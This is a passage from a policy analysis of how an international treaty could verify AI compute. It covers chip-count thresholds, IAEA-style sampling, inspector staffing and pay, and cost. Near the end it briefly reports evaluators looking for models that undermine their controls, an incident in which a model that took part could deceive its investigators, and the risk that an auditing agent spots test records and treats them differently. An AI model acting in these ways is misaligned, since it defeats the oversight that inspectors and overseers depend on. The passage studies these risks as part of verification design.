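The lowest threshold in this range comes from MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Owners of larger clusters would have to move them into such facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

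The number looks extreme until one compares it with the training limit in the same proposal. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²² operations. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the time that a cluster of N H100-equivalents needs to reach the ban is:

time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (N × 2 × 10¹⁵)

At peak performance, 16 H100-equivalents would take about a year to reach the training limit, 1,000 would take less than six days, and 10,000 about 14 hours. Real training runs get perhaps half of peak performance, which doubles these times. If a regime ignored clusters below 1,000, a cluster just under that size could therefore finish a forbidden run in under two weeks, though a cluster of 100 would need nearly four months. A treaty that allowed much larger training runs could also exempt much larger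 clusters.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two standard servers. Eight of Google's TPUv7 chips already exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and as chips improve, the same limit will apply to smaller and smaller machines. It would cover universities, hospitals and ordinary companies.

Consolidation would shorten the list of sites considerably. The clusters of 16 to 1,000 in the table hold about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2 alone. If owners moved everything from clusters below 10,000 into new sites of 100,000 each, they would need fewer than 70 new sites, and about 550 monitored sites would replace 16,000 scattered ones. But these chips would need at least 6 gigawatts of capacity, well over a third of what all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list have now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the data centers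 it had tracked by late 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt. Owners would therefore have to leave many small clusters where they were for some time or switch them off.

Inspectors would also have to find the small clusters before accounting for them, and a few servers in an office building lack the cooling equipment that makes a large data center easier to detect. Scher and colleagues would give the search to intelligence agencies and domestic police, who would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They also warn that delay will make the search harder, because chips will spread to more places. Little of this work would appear in an inspectorate's budget, but the inspectorate would still have to judge whether the search had been thorough enough.

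### The comparison with the IAEA

With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a chip inspectorate would have about 500 sites, roughly a third of the IAEA's nearly 1,400. With a threshold of 1,000 it would have about one and a half times as many sites as the IAEA, and with a threshold of 16 more than eleven times as many. The number of sites is the fair comparison for planning visits, because inspectors travel to sites, but it is imperfect because some of the IAEA's sites are small laboratories with far less to count than a data center with 10,000 chips.

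Comparing chips with significant quantities is much less fair, because one significant quantity is enough for a bomb, while no one can train a powerful AI model on one chip. The IAEA had about 236,000 significant quantities under safeguards in 2023, so this comparison would make accounting for 30 million chips look about 130 times as large a task. The proper counterpart is the amount of missing compute that the parties to an agreement decided would matter. If they chose 16 H100-equivalents, the world would have about 2.2 million such amounts, nine times the IAEA's total. If they chose 1,000, it would have 35,000, about a seventh of the IAEA's total.

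## Does the inspection work grow with the number of chips?

If each check took five minutes, checking all of the world's roughly 30 million AI chips would take 2.5 million hours. That is about 312,000 eight-hour days, or 22 times the number of days IAEA staff spent in the field in 2023. An inspectorate can avoid almost all of this work by checking a random sample. The sample size depends mainly on what share of the chips could go missing before it mattered, and on how many places need a separate conclusion. The total number of chips hardly affects the sample size unless governments set the limit as a fixed number of missing chips instead of a share.

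### How a random sample works

Suppose a ledger lists a million chips and 1 percent of them are missing. An inspector picks an entry at random and goes to look for that chip. There is a 99 percent chance that it is there. The chance that two randomly chosen chips are both there is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and the chance that n chips are all there is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. So if a fraction f of the chips is missing:

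chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector must make at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f) checks, where f is the fraction of chips missing. That is 299 checks if 1 percent are missing and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. The formula does not include the total number of chips, so when 1 percent are missing, 299 checks are enough for a million chips or for 30 million.

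The formula allows an inspector to pick the same chip twice, which makes little difference unless the group is small. The IAEA uses one that takes the size of the group into account:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in the group, β is the agency's accepted chance of missing a violation, and D is the smallest number of items someone would have to take to get a significant quantity. With β at 5 percent and 1 percent of the items missing, the formula gives 259 checks for 1,000 chips, 296 for 10,000 and 300 for 30 million. The formula is an approximation that inspectors could work out on hand-held calculators in the early 1990s. *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that it gives somewhat more checks than necessary. The excess is at most three items in any case that matters for safeguards,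 according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

The IAEA often settles for less than 95 percent. It has three standard levels, and the table gives the number of checks for each.

| Chance of finding a missing chip | Checks if 1% are missing | Checks if 0.1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (IAEA "low") | 23 | 224 |
| 50% (IAEA "medium") | 69 | 693 |
| 90% (IAEA "high") | 230 | 2,302 |
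| 95% | 299 | 2,995 |

According to Lee and colleagues, the IAEA accepts a higher chance of missing something when a state is more credible or a facility is less sensitive. Lowering the chance of detection from 95 to 20 percent cuts the number of checks by a factor of 13.

These figures assume that an inspector who looks at a bad item always recognizes it. The IAEA multiplies the chance of picking a bad item by the chance of identifying it. If inspectors spotted only half of the fake chips they examined, they would need 598 checks instead of 299 to be 95 percent sure of catching a 1 percent loss.

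The sample also depends on how chips go missing. A thief would probably take a whole server, which often holds eight chips. An inspector would then learn little more from eight checks in one server than from one, so the sample should be 299 servers. The IAEA has similar sampling plans for fuel assemblies stored in baskets.

### When a fixed number of missing chips matters

One percent of 30 million chips is 300,000, enough for one of the largest data centers in the world. Few governments would accept a system that could reliably detect only losses that large. To detect the loss of a fixed number of chips, inspectors would need a sample that grows with the total. The next table applies the IAEA's formula to a world stock of 30 million chips, assuming a 95 percent chance of detection and five minutes to inspect each chip.

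| Missing chips that inspectors must notice | Checks | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 300 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 899 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 8,986 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 89,738 | 935 |
| 16 | 5.1 million | 53,000 |

If the stock doubled to 60 million chips, every check count in the table would roughly double. The work therefore grows with the number of chips if the size of the loss that matters stays the same, and the number of chips sold has been growing fast.

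*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using this kind of sampling to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory at random times, on average once every ten days, and record a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, check each one's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. Checking the serial number would also show that the owner had not resold the chip. The operator would have to match each fingerprint to a record of the training run that produced it.

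The number of checks depends on the smallest number of chips that could have done the forbidden run. Training a model with about 10²⁵ operations takes roughly 115,000 days of work by one H100, so a developer who wanted to finish in 30 days would need at least 3,820 H100s. In a world stock of 10 million H100s, that is 0.0382 percent. About 95 percent of those chips would have saved at least one snapshot during the 30 days. For a 90 percent chance of finding one of them:

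checks every 30 days = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.000382 × 0.95) = about 6,300

That comes to about 77,000 a year. Stretching the run over more months would use fewer chips but gain the developer almost nothing, because inspectors would sample each chip more times before the run ended. Larger runs require far fewer checks. With the same 10 million chips, Shavit calculated 2.4 million checks a year for a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but about 6,000 for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

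Shavit also looked several years ahead, to a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that is 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The world has roughly reached the stock Shavit considered, which is equal to 30 million H100s. The chips running at the end of 2026 are equal to between 31 and 39 million.

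The estimate depends heavily on the limit governments choose. At MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same method would take about ten times as many checks and about 2,300 inspectors. Shavit's scheme is also designed to catch only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run looks the same as one from a legal run that stopped before exceeding the limit. To catch runs just over the limit, inspectors would have to halve the size they test for, which would double the number of checks.

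### Checking each site

Reading the serial numbers of 2,995 chips would take about 250 hours, or 31 working days, but getting to them would take much longer. If the earlier estimate of how the world's chips are distributed by cluster size is right, a random sample of 2,995 would be spread over nearly 1,000 sites. It would include chips from all of the 75 or so largest sites, most of those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents and about a quarter of those with 1,000 to 10,000. If one inspector spent a day at each site and two days traveling for each visit, the inspections would take about 3,000 days.

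Shavit suggests operators could instead ship the servers to a neutral inspection site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. This might suit companies that do not want inspectors in their buildings, though it would take servers out of service.

Even if every chip in a worldwide sample is accounted for, a large loss at one site could also go undetected. If someone emptied a data center of 3,000 chips, only 0.01 percent of the world's 30 million would be missing, and a sample of 2,995 would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. Governments would probably want to know that each country, and perhaps each large site, had kept its chips, which would require a separate sample for each. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss at each of 1,000 sites, inspectors would need about 299,000 checks. At five minutes each, the checks would take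 about 3,100 eight-hour days.

That is less than a quarter of the IAEA's 14,302 field days in 2023, but the IAEA's figure includes travel and rest. If two inspectors each spent two days at a site and two days traveling, one visit would take eight person-days, and visiting all 1,000 data centers once would take 8,000. Visiting each one twice a year, about the IAEA's average, would take 16,000 person-days, slightly more than the IAEA spends on all its sites.

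Baker (2023) reached a similar conclusion from rough calculations in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, judging that inspecting AI data centers would be about as expensive and disruptive as nuclear safeguards, or less so. The estimate assumed chips with features that help with verification, and it would not hold for every scope. A regime with 16,000 sites, roughly what MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents implies before any consolidation, would need 48,000 person-days to visit each site once, even at only three person-days per visit.

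Honest mistakes would add to the work, because data centers replace broken chips all the time and some ledger entries will be out of date. If 0.1 percent of entries were wrong for innocent reasons, 299,000 checks would turn up about 300 discrepancies a year, and someone would have to explain each one before inspectors could rule out theft. The IAEA draws up a further sampling plan when its first sample finds a defect. Under that rule, a single missing chip could lead to hundreds more checks at the same site. An inspectorate could reduce this work by tolerating a few unexplained gaps per site, but it would then need larger samples to distinguish real losses from record-keeping errors.

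### Visiting at the right time

Even a perfect count shows only that the chips were there on the day of the visit. An operator who knew the date could borrow servers from another data center, show them to the inspectors and send them back. The IAEA has the same problem with nuclear fuel. It usually gives a week's notice of routine inspections, or as little as 24 hours for plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. It sometimes inspects several facilities in a state at the same time so that no one can present the same material twice.

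The IAEA can also inspect on random dates with little notice. At some fuel factories, the operator declares its operations to the agency almost as they happen, through what the IAEA calls a "mailbox". On these visits, inspectors compare the latest declaration with what is in the plant. Because inspectors might check any declaration, the operator has a reason to keep all of them accurate, and the agency can cover every transfer without being there for each one. A data center could file similar declarations whenever a server arrived, left or broke down.

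Inspectors who visit on random dates are likely to catch a temporary loss only if they visit often enough. Suppose an operator lent out some chips for 60 days in a year, and inspectors who came during that time would always notice. Two visits on random dates would have a 30 percent chance of catching the loan, and twelve would have an 88 percent chance. An inspectorate with a fixed number of field days could visit some sites more often only by visiting fewer sites overall.

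### How the IAEA decides where to look hardest

The IAEA's legal limits on inspections already let effort grow more slowly than the amount of material. Under the standard agreement, a power reactor gets at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year, however much fuel it holds. For a plant with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the yearly maximum is 30 times the square root of the amount of material, or 450 person-days if that is greater. The IAEA measures the amount in "effective kilograms", which give more weight to material that is easier to use in a weapon. If such a plant went from 900 to 3,600 effective kilograms, the cap would only double, from 900 to 1,800 person-days.

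Within those limits, the agency makes a plan for each state, called a state-level approach. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how it does so for states where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. Agency staff first list the ways the state could get enough material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take, a step called acquisition path analysis. A state might, for example, take fuel from a declared reactor and separate the plutonium in a secret plant. Experts from more than a dozen member states helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that analysts working on different states would make the same assumptions.

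The agency classes a path as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more. It sets higher detection goals for short paths and for those that use the most sensitive material or processes. Staff then set a target for detecting each step on a path and choose the inspections or other measures that meet it. One visit can serve several targets, and analysts at headquarters do part of the search for secret plants.

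By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the new method to write or update plans for 45 states. The expected number of visits a year stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The method therefore redistributed effort but did not reduce it much. The IAEA had also wanted to stay within its existing resources, and it expects further gains from better technology and randomization.

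### How an inspectorate might rank data centers

For a treaty that limits training, the equivalent of a path to a bomb would be a way to complete a forbidden training run. Under MIRI's limit, even a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could complete such a run in under four months. That is well within the IAEA's range for a near-term path, and larger clusters are much faster. Inspectors who came once or twice a year would be unlikely to arrive during a run on a large cluster, so they would need records that outlast the run, such as Shavit's snapshots.

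Ranking sites by speed would put the biggest clusters first and a site with a few hundred older chips near the bottom, but under a treaty that tracks chips, inspectors also have to consider where chips are most likely to disappear. Chips held by resellers and smaller cloud companies are harder to trace than those of the five big American owners, and boxed chips in a warehouse are easier to steal or sell than servers installed in racks. A good ranking would probably combine a site's computing power with how often chips change hands there, how reliable the owner's past declarations were, and what else the inspectorate knew about the country.

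A site at the bottom of the list would still need some checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. They expect developers who broke a ban to hide the work this way, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites.

Ranking could save a lot of inspection work. At the same 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit the top 100 every year and make 299 checks at each. They could also visit a random third of the other 900 each year and make 23 checks at each, which gives the IAEA's "low" detection level of 20 percent for a 1 percent loss. If the large visits took eight person-days and the small ones three, the program would take 1,700 person-days a year, compared with 8,000 for a full check of every site.

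At a low-ranked site, though, inspectors would have only about a 7 percent chance each year of catching someone who had removed 1 percent of the chips. If the chips stayed missing, the chance would be about even over ten years. That might deter a company that feared prosecution, but probably not a government that needed the chips for only a few months. Ranking sites would also be political. The IAEA says it bases its goals on a state's technical capabilities, the type of agreement it has and the conclusion the agency has reached about it, so that it can treat states differently without discriminating. A chip inspectorate would need equally defensible rules before it inspected one company ten times as often as its rival.

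### Undeclared chips and false identities

Inspectors draw their samples from the ledger, so they will never draw the serial number of a chip that a company didn't declare. Even if all 299,000 checks passed, they would give no evidence about undeclared chips. The IAEA learned this from experience. Baker recounts that the early safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. The secret programs were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon.

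Inspectors can find some undeclared chips by picking servers at random from the racks at a declared site and looking them up in the ledger. The same sample-size formula applies, with f as the share of chips in the building that are not in the ledger. But this works only in buildings that inspectors enter. To find chips elsewhere, an inspectorate would have to rely on tracking them through the supply chain, as Shavit recommends and as Scher and Thiergart also do. But Shavit noted in 2023 that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which governments might be unable to find. The scheme cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to use only those chips, and later sales without a registry have increased the size of run it could miss.

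Sampling can fail even when every chip is on the list, because an operator could send a genuine chip to a secret site and leave a broken or older one in its place with a copied label. Inspectors who only scanned labels would miss the swap, however many chips they sampled. The genuine serial number is often burned into the chip, so inspectors could use software to read it. A stronger check would have the chip sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, but Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

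Inspectors could open servers to look for tampering or run a test that only the right model of chip could finish in time, but such checks take longer than a scan. At half an hour a chip, the 299,000 checks at 1,000 sites would take about 18,700 eight-hour days, not counting travel, which is more than all the IAEA's field days. An inspectorate could limit the extra work by scanning most of its sample and fully testing only a small random part. The IAEA similarly divides its samples between quick checks for missing material and slower, more precise measurements.

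## Who would the inspectors be, and what would they be paid?

A chip inspectorate could staff most visits with technicians and auditors on ordinary civil-service pay, because scanning serial numbers takes little training. It would also need a few electronics engineers to test hardware for tampering. If it had to judge what data centers were computing, it would need machine-learning specialists. AI companies pay senior specialists roughly four times what an IAEA inspector earns, and sometimes far more.

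### The skills each task takes

An inspector who counts chips has to find the right server in a large building, stick to the random sample when the operator offers an easier rack, and recognize a seal that someone has opened and replaced. A person who has worked in stock auditing or data-center maintenance could probably learn this in a few months. The office work is harder. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P4)* vacancy, which is a grade above the ordinary inspector, describes someone who coordinates inspections for particular countries, analyzes what the agency knows about them and trains newer colleagues. A chip inspectorate would need such people to follow up the few hundred discrepancies caused by honest mistakes that a large inspection program would find each year.

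The slower tests for swapped chips need engineers who can recognize altered firmware or soldering, but few would be needed if most checks were quick scans. If one in a hundred of the 299,000 yearly checks included a half-hour test, the tests would take about 190 eight-hour days, roughly one engineer's working year. Travel, laboratory work and follow-up would multiply that, but a small team could probably do the work.

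To judge a workload, inspectors would have to read training code and logs, estimate how much computation a run used, and notice when an operator has split a forbidden run into several innocent-looking jobs. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026) explains why this is new for arms control. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to assess how dangerous a capability is. The procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work, whereas the researchers expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need regular retraining.

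In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a scheme that might need fewer specialists on site. Data centers would contain simple, purpose-built verification devices, and governments would jointly build a data center that both sides trusted to run confidential checks. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Engineers would still have to design and vet the equipment, but they could do much of that in one place.

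### Checking the pay gap

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine-learning engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit from fields with few private employers, but most AI inspectors would be people the AI industry also wanted to hire.

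Official figures broadly support the lower range. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* vacancy, which closed in February 2026, offered an estimated total of $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. Under the IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff*, staff receive a tax-free base salary set by the International Civil Service Commission, plus a "post adjustment" that depends on the local cost of living. The base salary started at $64,121 in an IAEA vacancy for a safeguards post that required five years' experience, and at $103,165 in the agency's *Senior Inspector (P5)* vacancy. With an illustrative adjustment of 40 percent, these would come to about $90,000 and $144,000, so the range may be slightly low for senior inspectors.

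METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, pays far more than the inspectorates. It advertised a job for a specialist in investigating computer incidents at $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post (Ottenheimer, 2026).

| Post | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards post, five years' experience | From $64,121 | Tax-free base, before post adjustment |
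| IAEA senior inspector | From $103,165 | Tax-free base, before post adjustment |
| OPCW inspector | About $105,000 | Estimated total |
| METR incident investigator | $402,048–578,583 | Advertised salary |
| Senior machine-learning engineer | $500,000–3 million | Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate |

Tax narrows the gap. If an engineer on $500,000 paid 40 percent in tax, they would keep $300,000, which is nearly three times the OPCW inspector's pay instead of nearly five times.

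Some specialists accept much less than the market rate to work for a government. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff and advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000. An inspectorate could probably hire some good people at those salaries, though it would struggle to keep them if companies offered them more.

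Fifty specialists at a market rate of $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, a noticeable but manageable sum for a body the size of the IAEA's safeguards department. But an inspectorate inside the United Nations system would need an exemption from the salary scale to pay a machine-learning engineer several times what it paid the engineer's manager. It could instead hire contractors, or borrow experts whom governments continue to pay, as the IAEA already does. Borrowing experts saves money but may raise doubts about whom they work for.

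### Recruitment, training and limits on tenure

The IAEA's 2025 *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* vacancy required new inspectors to take a six-month training program, from March to August 2026. According to another IAEA advertisement for the grade, the Board of Governors must approve each inspector's assignment, and inspectors move between divisions to broaden their experience and stay impartial. A state can also reject an individual inspector. Such rejections could be a serious problem for chip inspections, because many of the people who understand large AI clusters are American or Chinese, and neither government would readily admit the other's engineers to its data centers.

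Inspectors' jobs are also temporary. The IAEA offers an initial three-year appointment that it can extend to seven years in total, according to a recruitment document on the website of WIPP, a US nuclear-waste repository. The IAEA's *Professional staff* guidance describes a policy of rotating professional staff out of the organization. The OPCW has a seven-year cap, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a brain drain. Its *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer* vacancy describes a "non-career organisation" and offers a first contract of two years.

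Under a seven-year cap, an inspectorate of 300 would have to replace at least one-seventh of its staff, about 43 people, every year. Six months of training would take up a fourteenth of a full term, or a sixth of the time served by someone who left after three years. The cap would matter less for machine-learning specialists, since many would leave sooner anyway and a steady flow of new ones would help the inspectorate keep up with the field. It would do more damage by forcing out inspectors who had learned how each company ran its sites and kept its records.

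The OPCW is a useful comparison because its inspectors visit private factories that make ordinary products, as chip inspectors would visit commercial data centers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 100 OPCW inspectors. The organization's 2026 budget is 82.9 million euros, including 33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the OPCW's member states, India noted that the budget provided for only 210 industry inspections in 2026, compared with 241 per year before the pandemic, and asked the organization to return to 241 in 2027.

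Dividing the verification budget by the 210 inspections gives about 158,000 euros per inspection. The true cost is lower, because the budget also pays for other work, including preparation for missions that may never happen. An OPCW (2025) progress report listed 11 new inspectors who had completed their initial training and described further courses for surprise inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. A chip inspectorate would also have to train people for a disputed case that might come once in ten years.

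### What outside AI evaluators can do

Until recently, outside researchers mostly tested AI models from their own offices. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six people from METR what it called employee-like access. Anthropic also supplied their workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had 35 staff in August, so the work at one company occupied about a sixth of them.

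METR has the money to hire more people than it can find. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said talent was the limit. METR had vacancies paying up to $503,000. Its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, enough to pay 35 people $500,000 each for four years. METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more AI company employees might join if governments set up a clear regulatory system, since METR's pay is close to theirs apart from company shares. A treaty inspectorate would offer a clear legal role, but if it paid UN salaries, its staff would earn much less.

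OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will work about 500 days in total, nearly 50 times the field time that the IAEA spends at an average site in a year. Transluce's pilot will last six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

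These teams study how models behave, which is more open-ended than checking whether a training run matches its declaration. Narrow tasks can take much less time. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Such tests could let an inspectorate use fewer specialists, because ordinary inspectors could run tests that specialists had designed.

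A company can waste specialists' time by tightly controlling their access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

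Inspectors with generous access would still have to make hard judgments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A treaty inspectorate would face the same problems when one government asked to see the evidence behind an accusation against another.

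Evaluators' independence depends partly on who might employ them next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An inspectorate that hired from AI companies would have to make recruits sell their shares and set rules about returning to the industry. Both requirements would discourage some of the people it most wanted to hire.

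### Export-control officers

Governments already send people to check where exported chips have gone. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security posts export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to foreign buyers to see whether controlled goods are where the buyers said they would be. Around 2024 the bureau had about a dozen of these officers, and one covered all of Southeast Asia. Embassy staff and agents on short trips helped it complete more than 1,000 checks a year on goods of all kinds.

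End-use checks resemble a chip count more closely than the evaluators' work does, and the officers who do them are on government pay. Coverage can be thin, because each check reaches one buyer on one day, the host government can delay or refuse it, and the officers must cover aircraft parts and machine tools as well as chips. The checks suggest that a small staff can investigate suspicious sales, but counting every large cluster would require many more people.

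### Using national authorities

A chip inspectorate could leave the routine work to national authorities, as the IAEA does when it relies on them to collect and report plant operators' figures. Some regions also have their own inspectors. Those from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, check civil nuclear material in member states alongside the IAEA. Brazil and Argentina have a joint agency, ABACC, that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

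For chips, national authorities could license data centers, collect inventories, make routine counts and correct clerical errors. International inspectors could then revisit a random tenth of the sites each year. With 1,000 data centers and eight person-days a visit, that would take 800 person-days a year. IAEA inspectors average 50 days a year in the field, and at that rate the work would need about 16 international inspectors. Covering every site would take 160.

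The saving from using national staff depends on whether governments can be trusted to report honestly, which is often what a treaty has to check. Suppose a country had 200 data centers, its authority falsified the counts at five of them, and inspectors revisited 20 at random. They would have about a 41 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. National staff would be more useful against thefts and illegal resales that their own government wanted to stop than against a training run it was hiding.

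Rival governments could also inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms-control treaties and found that bilateral ones used inspectors from the parties 95 percent of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Putting a team that size at each of the world's 75 or so largest AI sites would take about 2,250 people, more than eight times the IAEA's core group of inspectors. Data centers might need smaller teams, but stationing inspectors permanently would still take far more staff than yearly visits.

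### AI agents as readers of records

AI agents could do some of the office work, such as comparing inventories with sales and shipping records, querying mismatches and drafting the follow-up. Software could also screen camera footage. This automation might reduce the number of analysts more than the number of inspectors, who would still have to open racks and collect evidence in person.

When METR investigated a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, it used an OpenAI model to help analyze the records, with about $400,000 of computing credits donated by OpenAI, according to Ottenheimer. The model had taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledged that its methods could not reliably withstand deception by the model. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they received the full set only on the third. An inspectorate would do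 better to run its own models on its own computers and to get the complete records from the start.

The inspectorate would also need people to check the agents' work. If an agent cleared 10,000 inventory records, a person could re-examine about 300 of them at random, the same sample size that would reveal a 1 percent loss of chips. The inspectorate could also add false records and count how many the agent caught. These checks would work less well if the agent recognized the test records and treated them differently, so some of the inspectorate's few machine-learning specialists would have to work on its own software.

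## What would compute verification cost?

At the IAEA's average cost per visit, checking 1,000 data centers four times a year would cost about 242 million euros, compared with the 190 million the agency spent on nuclear safeguards in 2023. Few researchers have published cost estimates. Most of their figures cover only one part of the work, and several proposals describe the cost without giving numbers. Baker's 2023 paper comes closest to a full estimate, but it compares workloads rather than budgets.

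### Baker's three comparisons

Baker judged that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than those of nuclear safeguards or roughly similar, with "roughly similar" meaning less than ten times as large. The IAEA figure is 190 million euros, so a "roughly similar" cost could be nearly 1.9 billion euros. As stand-ins for cost, Baker also used the number of inspections, the number of items inspectors examine, and the output companies lose during visits.

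The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers in the world and presumed that far fewer held the most advanced AI chips. Chip factories would add few sites, because the main manufacturers, such as TSMC and Samsung, each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. The number of sites to inspect could therefore grow a good deal before the work exceeded the IAEA's. If that number grew too fast, governments could limit how many large AI data centers they authorized.

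Baker estimated that the IAEA checks 165,000 items a year. That total combines the 25,000 seals it checked in a year with 140,000 other items, assuming that 80 percent of 700 nuclear facilities took a full inventory each year and that inspectors examined 250 items at each. For chips, Baker supposed a world with 2.5 billion of them, in which a serious violation would use between 10,000 and 100,000 for a year. By the usual sampling formula, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one offending chip would require about 58,000 checks a year if the violation used 100,000 chips and 580,000 if it used 10,000, or between a third and three and a half times the IAEA's total. Baker divided both workloads by gross world product, reasoning that states care about costs in proportion to income and that a world with billions of AI chips would be richer.

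The third comparison concerns lost output. By Baker's figures, nuclear power sales are 0.4 percent of world output. If the average facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is 0.4 percent × 2/365, or about 0.002 percent of world output. To catch a violation that used 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 0.023 percent of all chips, regardless of the total number. Baker assumed that each check put 100 chips out of use for a day and, very cautiously, that AI chips produced all of world output. On those assumptions, the loss is 0.006 percent of world output, three times the nuclear figure. It would be much higher if inspectors had to stop chip factories to check how much they made.

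### The inspections behind the estimate

Baker's paper also sketches an inspection system as an illustration, not a recommendation. Each kind of inspection targets a particular way of cheating.

| Way of cheating | What inspectors would do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Move declared chips to a secret site | Choose serial numbers at random from the ledger and look for those chips | Data centers and chip stores |
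| Hide extra chips at a declared site | Count chips in the server rooms, look up some serial numbers, search other rooms and watch the exits | Data centers |
| Disable a chip's verification features | Examine randomly chosen chips for tampering | Data centers and chip stores |
| Report chips as destroyed but keep them | Watch the destruction | Disposal plants |
| Make more chips than declared | Look for undeclared machines and check what leaves the plant | Chip factories |

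Inspectors could combine the checks in the first three rows in a single visit. Baker notes that New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, merged several kinds of inspection this way. Verifying disposal could cost even less if owners had to store old chips until they were obsolete, because inspectors would have less reason to attend their destruction.

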